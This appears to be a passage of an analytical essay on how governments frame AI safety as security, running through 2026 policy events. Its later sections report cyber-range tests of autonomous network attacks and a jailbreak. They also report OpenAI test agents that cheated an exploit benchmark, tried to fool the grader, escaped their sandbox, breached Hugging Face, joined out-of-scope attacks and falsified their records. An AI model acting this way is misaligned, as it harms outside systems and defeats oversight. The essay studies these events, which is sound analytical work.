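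They also measured each term's place in the whole network. A term's degree centrality is the share of other terms it is linked to, and they treated the highest-scoring term as what officials see as the problem. Eigenvector centrality gives more weight to links with terms that are themselves well connected. They treated terms that scored high on this measure as the means by which officials govern.

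| | Highest degree centrality | Highest eigenvector centrality | Closest to "safety" by NPMI |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | high risk (0.367) | conformity assessment (0.455) | health (0.517) |
| United States | risk (0.388) | education (0.437) | robustness (0.383) |
| China | *anquan*, safety or security (0.286) | generated content (0.484) | stability (0.242) |

Guo and Zhang conclude that the three governments are regulating different things under the same name. Europe treats AI as a product that needs a certificate before sale. The United States treats it as a system that should work reliably, and leaves each sector to handle its own risks. China treats it as part of the social order, and holds providers responsible for the content their systems produce. Guo and Zhang call this difference "structural incommensurability". They argue that diplomats who agree on AI "safety" may have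 agreed on very little, and that more goodwill would not help because their governments have no common object to coordinate on.

The general point is plausible, and it would explain why the Bletchley text was so easy to sign. But the American figures are very weak. A term that appears once falls into exactly 15 windows as the window moves across the text, and "robustness" falls into 15, so the finding that American officials connect safety with robustness seems to rest on a single mention. "Finance", one of the main terms in the American network, appears six times. The rankings are also close. The published scores fit a network of 50 terms in which "risk" has 19 links in the American texts and "AI" and "right" have 18 each.

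Guo and Zhang give examples of their documents but no full list. The most frequent American term is "automated system", with 209 mentions, and "discrimination" and "surveillance" are also common, which suggests that civil rights guidance makes up much of the sample. "Security" appears only 25 times, surprisingly few for a collection that includes Biden's long order. The comparison with China is also difficult because *anquan* means both "safety" and "security", so a Chinese network will connect ideas that are separate in an English one, whatever the officials intend.

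"Humanity", "survival" and "extinction" are not among the leading terms for any of the three governments, which is the most telling result on whose survival is at stake. This suggests that the speeches of 2023 had little effect on the rules. It doesn't prove that officials never think about survival, because regulations are mostly about certificates, labels and sectors.

Guo and Zhang acknowledge that policy texts describe an ideal and that officials may act differently in practice. They go too far when they say that differences between institutions make coordination through technical adjustment "operationally impossible". Governments can agree on a particular act without sharing a definition of AI, as Biden and Xi did in Lima on nuclear launch decisions.

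### The dispute over Situational Awareness

Leopold Aschenbrenner believes AI is a danger to humanity, but his *Situational Awareness* presents it mainly as a matter of national security. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells classify the essays as national securitization, with China as the threat. The essays use the words "national security" 31 times and "humanity" six times. Of their seven uses of "existential", three describe the race with China and only one clearly refers to a danger to the species from AI.

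Critics who draw on Sears say that Aschenbrenner is repeating the pattern behind earlier failures. He presents the race as a fact that clear-sighted people must accept, whereas they think essays like his help to bring it about. Their best argument starts from his own forecast that superintelligence will need so much money and power that governments will have to take charge. If so, the race depends on persuading governments to run it, and without that persuasion there would be more time. They add that states would lose less from a pause than people suppose, since they would only be giving up an enormous expense they had not yet incurred.

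The critics also doubt that officials who had accepted supremacy as necessary for survival would ever use a lead to slow down. Secrecy would make a slowdown even less likely by shutting out the people most likely to object, as it shut out the atomic scientists who wanted international control.

Aschenbrenner's defenders reply that only the national security establishment can move fast enough. If superintelligence is a few years away, there may be no time to build a consensus among rival powers, while that establishment already has money, secure buildings and the authority to give orders. Politicians who dismiss AI safety as a left-wing cause may also listen to it. The critics have some sympathy with the point about time, but answer that governments drafted and negotiated the Baruch Plan in about a year. That plan, however, was never adopted.

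Part of this dispute is about how long alignment will take to solve. Aschenbrenner thinks researchers with a good lead could do it in months. If he is right, the lead is very valuable, but if alignment takes decades, no plausible lead is long enough.

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells take a middle position, pointing out that measures a state takes to protect itself can also protect others. A government that fears biological attack might make developers limit the biological knowledge in their models, which would make every other country safer too. It might make companies guard their model weights against Chinese spies, which would also keep the weights from terrorists. Acting through a national bureaucracy is also easier than starting with a treaty. They cite the history of biological weapons, in which states gave up their programmes out of national interest before negotiating the ban.

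Sears used this same case to show what can happen when great powers agree about a danger to humanity. The order of events favours Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells's interpretation, at least for the United States. But unlike biological weapons, advanced AI would not be easy to give up, so national interest may lead to safeguards against misuse but not to limits on how capable the models become.

### Secret systems and public ones

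Governments may find it easier to securitize some kinds of AI than others. In *High vs. Low AGI*, Max (2025) separates two kinds of future AGI. "Low" AGI would be commercial, open to the public, and answerable to regulators and customers. "High" AGI would belong to the state and serve its armed forces and intelligence agencies. The names come from an old distinction in international relations between high politics (survival and security) and low politics (trade and technical cooperation).

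Max explains the difference with a theory from psychology, according to which people think concretely about things close to them and abstractly about things far away. An engineer who works with a commercial model every day knows its faults, and will compare any talk of a threat to civilization with that experience. Almost nobody has seen a rival's secret military system, so a frightening description of it meets little resistance. Max gives three conditions under which officials could move commercial AI into the high category:

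- The technology comes plausibly close to giving a decisive military advantage.
- The state gets control of access, by classifying research and restricting who may work on it.
- Rivalry with another power has already made people ready to believe in the threat.

His example of success is the American chip controls of October 2022, which turned a commercial supply chain into a security matter. The second condition is the most interesting of the three because a government can create it alone. If officials classify the most advanced research, fewer people will be able to contradict official claims about it.

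The paper is conceptual and has no data, and the events of 2023 fit its argument only partly. Senators who had tried ChatGPT talked mostly about everyday harms. But the people who warned of extinction included Hinton, Altman and others who had more direct experience of the technology than almost anyone, and familiarity had not made them less afraid.

Max predicts that cooperation on commercial AI could continue for a long time beside secret competition over military AI. As a precedent, he cites a 2020 study of relations between Russia and the European Union, which found that trade in energy had survived years of political crisis. That was true at the time, but after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022, its share of the EU's gas imports fell from about 45 per cent to about 19 per cent in three years. Commercial AI would probably be harder to keep separate from military competition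 than the gas trade was from political conflict, because companies already sell versions of the same models to the public and to armed forces.

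## January to August 2026: tests and incidents give governments cases to act on

Until the end of 2025, officials who worried about advanced AI relied mostly on forecasts, scenarios and developers' statements. In the spring and summer of 2026, they got actual cases. A British government laboratory watched a model take over a simulated company network. The US government cut off access to two commercial models. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's systems without being told to. An agent is a model that uses software tools to work through a task with little supervision. These cases all concerned computer security, so they are much weaker evidence about biological weapons or human survival.

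### A simulated attack that a model could finish

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on "cyber ranges", imitation networks built for them to attack. One of these, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a company's network, from reconnaissance to full control. AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete it. In April, AISI tested Claude Mythos Preview, a new model from Anthropic. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, the model was the first to finish the attack, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, and completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

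By May the institute had tested a newer version of Mythos Preview, which finished The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts and a second range, Cooling Tower, in 3 of 10. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 finished The Last Ones in 3 of 10. Ten attempts are too few to tell how much better the newer version was, since three successes would fit a true success rate of anything from about 7 to 65 per cent, and six would fit 26 to 88 per cent. But the first result was probably not a fluke, because models from two companies could finish The Last Ones.

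The ranges were easier than a real target. The testers told the model to attack and gave it access to a network that nobody was defending, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore claimed only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems by itself once it had access. It could not say how the model would do against well-defended systems.

The institute also tracks how long a cyber task models can complete with 80 per cent reliability, measured by the time a human expert would take. If that length doubles every *d* months, then in a year it grows by a factor of

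2^(12/*d*)

In late 2025, AISI reported a doubling time of 8 months, which is growth of about 2.8 times a year. By February 2026 its estimate was 4.7 months, or about 5.9 times a year. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then beat both trends. AISI would not say whether a faster trend had begun, partly because it was running out of hard tasks. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and Mythos Preview solved all six every time.

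In *The AI Security Landscape*, a representative of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, said that the models' cyber skills followed a longstanding trend and were not an unexpected jump. The Forum still accepted that the models posed credible risks to critical infrastructure. The skills may have followed the trend, but that isn't very comforting, because a capability that doubles every few months can stay on trend and still develop faster than a defence ministry planned for.

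Security agencies had practical reasons to care about these tests. Government staff had run them and could repeat them on the next model, whereas RAND's 2025 extinction scenarios came without probabilities. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, which advises organizations on defending their networks, could use the results directly. Agencies also had to think about who would have these abilities next. AISI found that the best open-weight model it tested, GLM-5.2, trailed the leading closed models by 4 to 7 months on cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. Anyone can download an open-weight model, so a company that restricts access to a dangerous model may give defenders only about half a year to prepare.

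### Review before release, if the developer agrees

In May, President Trump called off an order on reviewing advanced models when technology executives had already gathered at the White House to watch him sign it, according to Cooper, Cease and colleagues (2026), in *New AI Executive Order*. They place the order in the wake of reports that new models could find and exploit software flaws at scale. Roll Call's *Executive order sets voluntary cyber reviews for advanced AI* (2026) attributes the delay to concerns about regulation. Trump signed a revised version on 2 June. The text, Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave officials 60 days to design a scheme that works as follows:

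1. A developer may ask the government whether a model it is building counts as a "covered frontier model". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides, using classified tests of the model's cyber capabilities.
2. If it does count, the developer may give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners".
3. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that operators of critical infrastructure, for example, can find and repair their weak points early.

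The 30-day period ends at the release to partners, so the public release could come later. The May draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The Treasury, the NSA and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency lead the work. The Commerce Department has only a consulting role, although its Center for AI Standards and Innovation already had voluntary testing agreements with major developers. Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) describes those agreements as covering biological and chemical risks as well as cyber ones.

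Austin and Barsky (2026) call the order a notable shift for an administration that had favoured a nearly hands-off approach. The order changes who examines the models, since a signals intelligence agency now decides which ones qualify. But only federal agencies have binding tasks. Companies have no duty to take part, and Trump wrote that nothing in the scheme authorizes a mandatory licence, which Altman had asked the Senate for in 2023. The order also covers only cyber capabilities, so the ability to help design a pathogen or evade its operators would not make a model qualify.

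By this reference's standard, Trump made several bodies responsible for addressing a danger, but he described that danger as "new national security considerations", which falls well short of a threat to survival. He also told prosecutors to prioritize cases against anyone who uses AI to break into computers, which assumes that a person is behind the attack.

### Anthropic's models go dark for eighteen days

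On 12 June, ten days after the administration signed an order with no compulsory measures, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban also covered foreigners in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. American export law treats giving a foreigner access to controlled technology as an export, even when it happens inside the country. Anthropic concluded that it could comply only by switching both models off for everyone, and did so.

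Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) is the fullest public account of the reasons for the directive, and it comes from the company that received it. Anthropic wrote that the letter gave no details, but that it understood officials had learned of a "jailbreak", a way to get round a model's safeguards. It said the jailbreak amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws. The company had reviewed a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, which were already known and which other public models could find without a jailbreak. It argued that applying the same standard to everyone would stop nearly all new releases. It agreed that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but through a fair and open process set out in statute.

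Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order unprecedented, and Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* describes it as the first known American use of export controls in this way. Lutnick, the commerce secretary, withdrew the order on 30 June. In a post quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, he cited his department's evaluation of "diversion risks", the risk that the models would reach people who should not have them. Access returned the next day under what Bove's *Anthropic’s AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff* (2026) called a "fragile truce". Sobhan's *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) reports that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6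 to vetted partners.

For securitization theorists, this is a better example of an exceptional measure than anything in Biden's 2023 order. Overnight, officials shut down a product with hundreds of millions of users, on national security grounds that they did not explain publicly. They did not need to persuade Congress or voters first, because they used a power they already had. But export controls were an odd tool for the job, because they restrict access by nationality, and an American criminal could have used the same jailbreak as a foreign one.

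### The breach of Hugging Face

On 16 July, Hugging Face, a company that hosts shared AI models and datasets, disclosed that intruders had got into its systems. The intruders turned out to be AI agents that OpenAI was testing.

OpenAI had been running a test called ExploitGym, in which an agent has to break into software and retrieve a hidden answer. It had launched tens of thousands of agents, each of which was supposed to work alone and without internet access. Agents built on an unreleased research model caused most of the later trouble. The dates below come from OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

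| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for others in a shared internal system |
| Late May | A team at OpenAI notices agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet |
| 4–8 July | The agents' activity causes an outage; OpenAI rebuilds the system and resumes testing |
| 11–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 13–19 July | Agents break further into OpenAI's own research systems |
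| 19–20 July | An alert sets off an investigation, which links the agents to Hugging Face |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part in public |

The agents ran their own code on dozens of Hugging Face's servers and obtained what OpenAI calls limited private data. They also used an application belonging to a customer of Modal, a cloud company, and took full control of a group of OpenAI's research computers. OpenAI says its own customers' data was unaffected. Willison (2026) notes in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked Hugging Face to cancel some credentials and heard that Hugging Face had already done so. OpenAI's summary gives the dates when it told Hugging Face and the public, but does not mention telling any government.

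Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) stresses that OpenAI missed several earlier signs, and OpenAI accepts this. The people who handled the July outage did not understand what a colleague's team had seen in May.

The test was unfair, which partly explains the agents' behaviour. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and some of those were impossible. The 198 unsolved tasks made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with one another during the incident. Agents mostly did the tasks they could do and looked for ways to cheat when given impossible ones.

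### What outside investigators could establish

OpenAI let in three investigators. Two were from METR, a non-profit that grew out of the team that tested GPT-4 in 2023, and one was from Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face.

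Within about four hours the agents had worked out how to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. But they had read a paper about ExploitGym and believed that an automatic marker would check how they got the answer. So they spent days trying to learn how the marker worked and how to fool it, and they attacked Hugging Face mainly to look for clues. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so the agents could have submitted their answers without doing any of this.

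The investigators have good evidence of behaviour that matters for the argument about loss of control. The agents divided up work, and one of them assigned jobs to many others. Some wrote in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task, but joined anyway. Agents also worked on disguising their own records. Greenblatt (2026), summarising the findings, puts the share of transcripts with falsified entries at over 7 per cent, though all the fakes he and his colleagues saw were small and obvious experiments. He adds that the agents only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people rather than the marker.

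The investigation can support only limited conclusions. The investigators had six days on OpenAI's premises and studied little outside the week of 7 to 13 July, a limit that Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) attributes to OpenAI. They did not examine the company's safeguards, the full extent of the damage or the plans to prevent a repeat. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, although they say that the text acknowledges any important removal. They took no payment, but used about $400,000 of free computing credits. They had over a thousand very long transcripts to read, so they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents that they call "often-unreliable".

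Wijk and colleagues also admit to worrying that a harsh report would discourage other companies from inviting investigators in. A commenter on the LessWrong forum version, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, blamed OpenAI for setting such terms and wanted investigators to have the kind of access that American air crash investigators get. That comparison seems right, because air crash investigators do not depend on the airline's goodwill.

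### Loss of control or poor security

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models, including Mythos 5, had breached three outside organizations during tests the company had set up wrongly, with the first breach in April, according to Anadolu Agency. MeriTalk (2026), citing *The New York Times*, reported that Anthropic's agents also submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's website during testing between May and August. METR had already documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

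One reading is that these incidents resulted from faults in configuration and security practice. Breakthrough Journal makes this case about the Hugging Face attack, arguing that training had rewarded cheating, OpenAI gave the agents impossible tasks and huge amounts of computing power, the enclosure was not secure, and the company had left its usual safeguards off. The two writers, who say they have no special expertise in AI, see little evidence that the agents acted "of their own volition", and point out that every prominent incident happened in testing or training. They compare such tests to flying a prototype aircraft until something breaks. A Hugging Face employee who helped investigate the attack told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

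OpenAI's findings support much of this. In later experiments, the model's tendency to attack infrastructure fell more than a hundredfold when it was given the instructions and software that ordinary ChatGPT users get. The company also says its current monitoring would have alerted staff more than a day before the breach, though it had improved that monitoring with hindsight.

The incidents can also be read as early signs of loss of control. OpenAI, which called the breach a "warning shot", had tested the enclosure beforehand, but the agents got out through previously unknown flaws. A hundredfold reduction from seven hundred still leaves seven, and it took only one agent to start the message board. The argument for loss of control does not depend on volition. Its first step is that a system pursues an aim its makers did not intend, and a system that learned to cheat in training and then cheated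 its way into another company's servers is already doing that.

The readings conflict less than their supporters suggest. In May, before any of this became public, the Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (2026) applied a standard security formula to AI:

risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

A badly configured test is normally a vulnerability that an enemy might exploit. The Federation warned that the line between vulnerability and threat may blur with very autonomous systems, because weak oversight could turn the system itself into the threat. That fairly describes what happened in July. Still, OpenAI's staff stopped the tests once they noticed, eight days after the attack on Hugging Face began. The agents had evaded oversight and carried out a long plan, two of the three abilities listed in Bengio's 2026 report as necessary for an escape. The published findings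 contain no sign of the third, preventing people from taking countermeasures.

### Inquiries, and a rule that did not reach the model

OpenAI's response went further than any government required. It locked away the research model, paused reinforcement learning (training by reward) on the latest models it meant to release, and was still holding back its largest planned training run when it published its findings on 26 August. No leading company had paused in 2023 when tens of thousands of people asked them to.

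Official inquiries were slower. Senator Josh Hawley opened one into OpenAI in early September, according to Axios. On 30 September, a Federal Trade Commission official confirmed to Reuters that the agency was looking into the whole industry, but Axios reported that this inquiry had begun before OpenAI disclosed its part in the breach. By October, state attorneys general and foreign authorities were also investigating AI companies over alleged harms, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord, Executive Orders* (2026).

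"If your product does that, you are responsible," Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, said in October of AI that hacks websites, according to MeriTalk. He cited the visa applications as a reason to consider making companies report such incidents. His position would make sense on either side of the dispute about the agents' goals.

The June order would have done little about the July breach even if every company had joined its scheme. The government's period of access ends when a developer releases a model to its partners, and OpenAI never intended to release the model behind most of the attack. Biden's cancelled reporting rule had applied to training runs whether or not a release followed, so it would probably have required OpenAI to tell the government that the model existed.

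## September to December 2026: heads of government take up the issue

On 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, asked the AI industry to slow down. Within three weeks the UN Security Council had met to discuss AI, Trump and Xi had agreed that their governments would talk about it, and Trump had given AI a new official name.

### Amodei's case for going slower

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for changing his mind. The first was that AI had been advancing far faster since about the summer, mainly because companies were using it to build its successors. The second was the breach of Hugging Face by a swarm of agents in July. He argued that a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could have caused a catastrophe. He worried that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm might take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and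 do hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

Britain's AI Security Institute had estimated in February that the length of cyber tasks a model could complete was doubling every 4.7 months, which offers a rough check on those dates. At that rate, the tasks would become about 2.4 times as long in 6 months and 5.9 times as long in 12.

Nobody knows whether agents that could handle tasks a few times longer could seize the world's computers and keep them despite efforts to retake them. Damage on that scale would also fall well short of an existential catastrophe in Bostrom's sense. Amodei expected the possible damage to keep growing after that.

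He proposed three steps:

1. Every leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, permanent access like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety promises, report incidents, and examine training as well as finished models.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

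Anthropic committed to the first step, and Amodei called on governments to require it of the other companies. He compared it to banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. He expected parts of the second step to need government support because they are legally difficult. Competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.

Amodei did not want companies to stop training models. He thought a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because researchers could have learned little about dangerous models from the weak ones of the time, just as they could learn little about human psychology from experiments on bacteria. By 2026 he thought models were good enough to learn from, and that an extra year or two of alignment research could greatly reduce the risk. He gave a better account of how the extra time would be used than the pause letter's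 signatories had. But his argument assumes that lessons from present models will apply to much more capable ones, which many people who fear loss of control doubt.

Altman replied that he agreed, and that OpenAI would also admit independent evaluators, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right", but added that research was unlikely to slow and that companies could instead choose not to release new capabilities to the public. Withholding public releases would not have prevented the July attack, since OpenAI never meant to release the model behind most of it. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* notes that neither reply endorsed the whole plan.

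Others objected to who was making the proposal. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that a commercial race makes the worst outcomes more likely, but asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. He notes that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that kept every company in its present position would benefit the leader most, so this is a new form of the capture objection of 2023. Amodei could answer that he had asked governments to impose evaluators on everyone, including Anthropic, but in September only the voluntary part of his plan had begun.

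Amodei's plan was also hard for Beijing to accept. He wanted any slowdown to leave the United States and its allies ahead, and he backed restrictions on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Alberto's newsletter article *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* quotes the *Global Times*, a Chinese Communist Party newspaper, which called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development and preserve Washington's "monopolistic hegemony". Chip controls do create a real difficulty for the plan, because they limit China's ability to race but also give it less reason to believe that the United States would slow down if China did. Trump rejected the slowdown too, and Alberto quotes him as saying that "whoever wins AI wins".

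### The Security Council on 23 September

France convened the Security Council while world leaders were in New York for the General Assembly. The day before, Trump had told the Assembly that the United States "rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme to control" AI, according to The Indian Express, though he also said that his country would be careful. Because the United States can veto any Council resolution, the Council had no prospect of creating a regulator.

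Amodei, who told the Council that AI could endanger humanity as a whole, came with specific requests. Hürriyet Daily News lists four:

- agreements that ban the use of AI to develop biological weapons;
- common standards for testing models;
- stronger systems for evaluation and verification;
- international mechanisms for reporting serious safety incidents.

Amodei's first request would add less than it seems to, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop biological weapons by any method. The convention has no system for checking compliance, and his other requests would provide something similar to one for AI. Altman asked for less, saying that laboratories in San Francisco should not make the most important decisions alone and that accountable governments should help shape them.

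Clément Delangue, a co-founder of Hugging Face, said his company had used a Chinese AI model to defend itself against OpenAI's agents because comparable American tools had more restrictions. Safeguards meant to hinder attackers had therefore hindered a defender. His account also complicates the idea that American safety depends on keeping ahead of Chinese AI, since a Chinese model helped defend against American agents.

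While the Council was meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, told reporters in New York that an OpenAI agent had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. A deliberate intrusion by another state would have caused a diplomatic incident, but diplomats have no settled procedure for an intrusion by a foreign company's software that nobody ordered.

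Yoshua Bengio spoke as co-chair of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which the General Assembly created in 2025. The panel is the closest member states have come to setting up a UN body on AI like the IPCC, which Guterres had suggested as one model in 2023. The panel's 40 members assess the evidence and report every year but do not prescribe policy. Bengio told the Council that the dangers were "real and imminent" and that no member could contain them alone. "Imminent" goes further than the February international report he led. The July breach, which happened between the two statements, may explain the change.

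The United States was the government most opposed to international rules. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science and technology adviser, told the Council, "You cannot govern technology you do not understand." He wanted international bodies to share best practices so that each country could build its own expertise. Sunak had given much the same reason in 2023 for not rushing to regulate. It is a respectable argument for delaying detailed rules, but Amodei argued from the same premise that people should develop the technology more slowly until they understand it.

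Fu Cong, the Chinese ambassador, called for better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation, and for development and security to be given equal importance. France's foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, wanted an international framework to regulate AI. Ed Miliband, the British foreign secretary, said governments could not leave it to technology companies to protect the public.

The American position had changed the most since the Council's first meeting on AI in 2023. The Biden administration had promoted voluntary guidelines and a declaration on military AI, while Trump's officials argued in New York against a global scheme. China's position had changed little. According to these accounts, none of the three largest powers at the meeting offered to limit what its own companies or armed forces could build.

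### A one-page accord

On 29 September Trump gave a lunch at the White House for technology executives and then signed an agreement with six of them. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence is one page long. The other signatories, as listed in El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?*, were Amodei, Musk of xAI, Sundar Pichai of Google, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of the chip company Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Business Standard's *US AI accord* sets out its four layers:

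1. The company monitors the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, particularly for cyber, biological and chemical dangers. It also makes sure that they do not hack or enter computer systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and gets any faults repaired.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator checks them as well.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from both and makes sure that the company acts on them.

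The accord improves on Trump's June order in two ways. It applies during training, so it covers models that a company never intends to release, including the kind that attacked Hugging Face. It also mentions alignment and unintended hacking, which the June order left out. The summer's incidents probably led Washington to take up this danger again.

The accord's weaknesses are in its enforcement. Each company picks its own auditor and the accord sets no common testing method, although the companies agreed to meet regularly to work on standards. The auditors report to the company's own board, which may have reasons to keep bad news quiet before a product launch. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Trump called it "morally binding" and, according to Crowell & Moring, "self-policing".

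In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, Amodei (2026) wrote that the accord advocated steps similar to his embedded evaluators. This comparison is generous, because an auditor who checks a company's controls and reports to its board is much less independent than a permanent team that can look at training runs and report incidents to outsiders. The accord may be most useful as a standard to which others can hold the companies. As with the voluntary commitments of 2023, a broken promise might also give the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) grounds to act.

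### "Super Intelligence" does not mean superintelligence

On the day of the accord, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace the terms "artificial intelligence" and "AI" with "Super Intelligence" and "SI". Hindustan Times' *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’* prints the full text. The order applies to letters, websites, reports and policy documents, as far as the law permits, and leaves existing regulations and contracts unchanged.

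**The official term has a different meaning from the technical one.** To researchers, superintelligence is AI far better than people at nearly all cognitive tasks, and nobody has shown that it exists. Under the order, Super Intelligence means whatever federal law already called artificial intelligence. Business Today's *'AI is like fake news'* summarizes that legal definition as a machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations or decisions in pursuit of objectives that people have set, which includes spam filters. When an American official after September 2026 talks about the risks of SI, it is safest to take SI to mean AI unless the official explains otherwise.

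Trump gave his science adviser 60 days, until 28 November, to propose a new legal definition that reflected the capabilities of advanced systems. Under the order, the existing definition stays in force until Congress or the president replaces it.

Trump had used the new name at the General Assembly a week earlier, saying that the word "artificial" made the technology "sound fake", according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. Hindustan Times interpreted the change as an attempt to improve the technology's reputation at home, citing a Quinnipiac University poll in which 71 per cent of respondents wanted stricter guardrails for AI and 73 per cent said they would oppose a new data centre in their community. The text of the order supports this reading, as it refers to "limitless opportunities" and mentions no dangers.

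Trump chose a name that makes the technology sound grander, but he did not claim that it threatened anyone's survival, so the change was not a securitizing move. It did leave officials without a distinct term for the systems that worry researchers most. Anyone who took the October 2025 call for a prohibition to a federal agency a year later would first have to explain that it did not cover ordinary AI such as spam filters. Press coverage already mixes the two meanings. A November report by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, calls the software that armies use now "SI" and a few paragraphs later quotes an essay about "superintelligence" in the older sense.

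### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a task force called the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October. Its first purpose is to ensure that "America continues to lead the World in Super Intelligence", as he wrote in a post reproduced in Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*. It is also supposed to protect Americans' interests and coordinate the government's dealings with consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations.

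Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads the Super Intelligence Force. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* names three vice chairs: Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal government's personnel office. Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm of Marc Andreessen, who in 2023 compared AI company heads seeking licences to bootleggers. Carter's (2026) *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* lists Vice President Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent among the other members. Hindustan Times adds Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, and lists former secretary of state Condoleezza Rice as an outside participant.

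The White House released few details, so most of what is known about the Force's charter comes from press reports. The Force is to study the risks of AI to finance, energy, transport, agriculture, emergency services and the water supply, as well as threats to biosecurity. It has 120 days to report to Trump on these risks, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the harm that excessive regulation might do. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), it started work in mid-October, so its report is due in February 2027.

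Under the most important item in its reported charter, Trump's task force is to consider whether the law should require AI laboratories to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and attempts to get round their safeguards. This legal duty would be related to one that Biden had imposed and Trump had revoked. In the meantime, Stan reports, the Force told the companies to report incidents, warning that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated".

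MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness* describes a television interview on 12 October in which Kupor gave the clearest account of the members' thinking. He wanted the government to be able to verify companies' safety claims. Auditors might report to company boards, as under the accord, but officials would keep the power to check compliance and enforce it. That would make a version of the accord binding. He said "There is no magical kill switch" and opposed a broad slowdown because foreign adversaries would carry on.

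He also cited existing product liability law, which makes a company pay for harm its products cause. Liability works well for accidents a company can survive, but it deters much less when the harm could exceed everything the company owns, and nobody could enforce it if everyone were dead.

Clayton, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term, took financial regulation as his model. He pointed out that the commission and the Federal Reserve had developed ways to manage risk in dialogue with the industry. But bankers take part in that dialogue knowing that those agencies can fine a bank or restrict its business. Nothing published by early October gave the Force comparable powers, or even a role in enforcing the accord, according to El Cronista.

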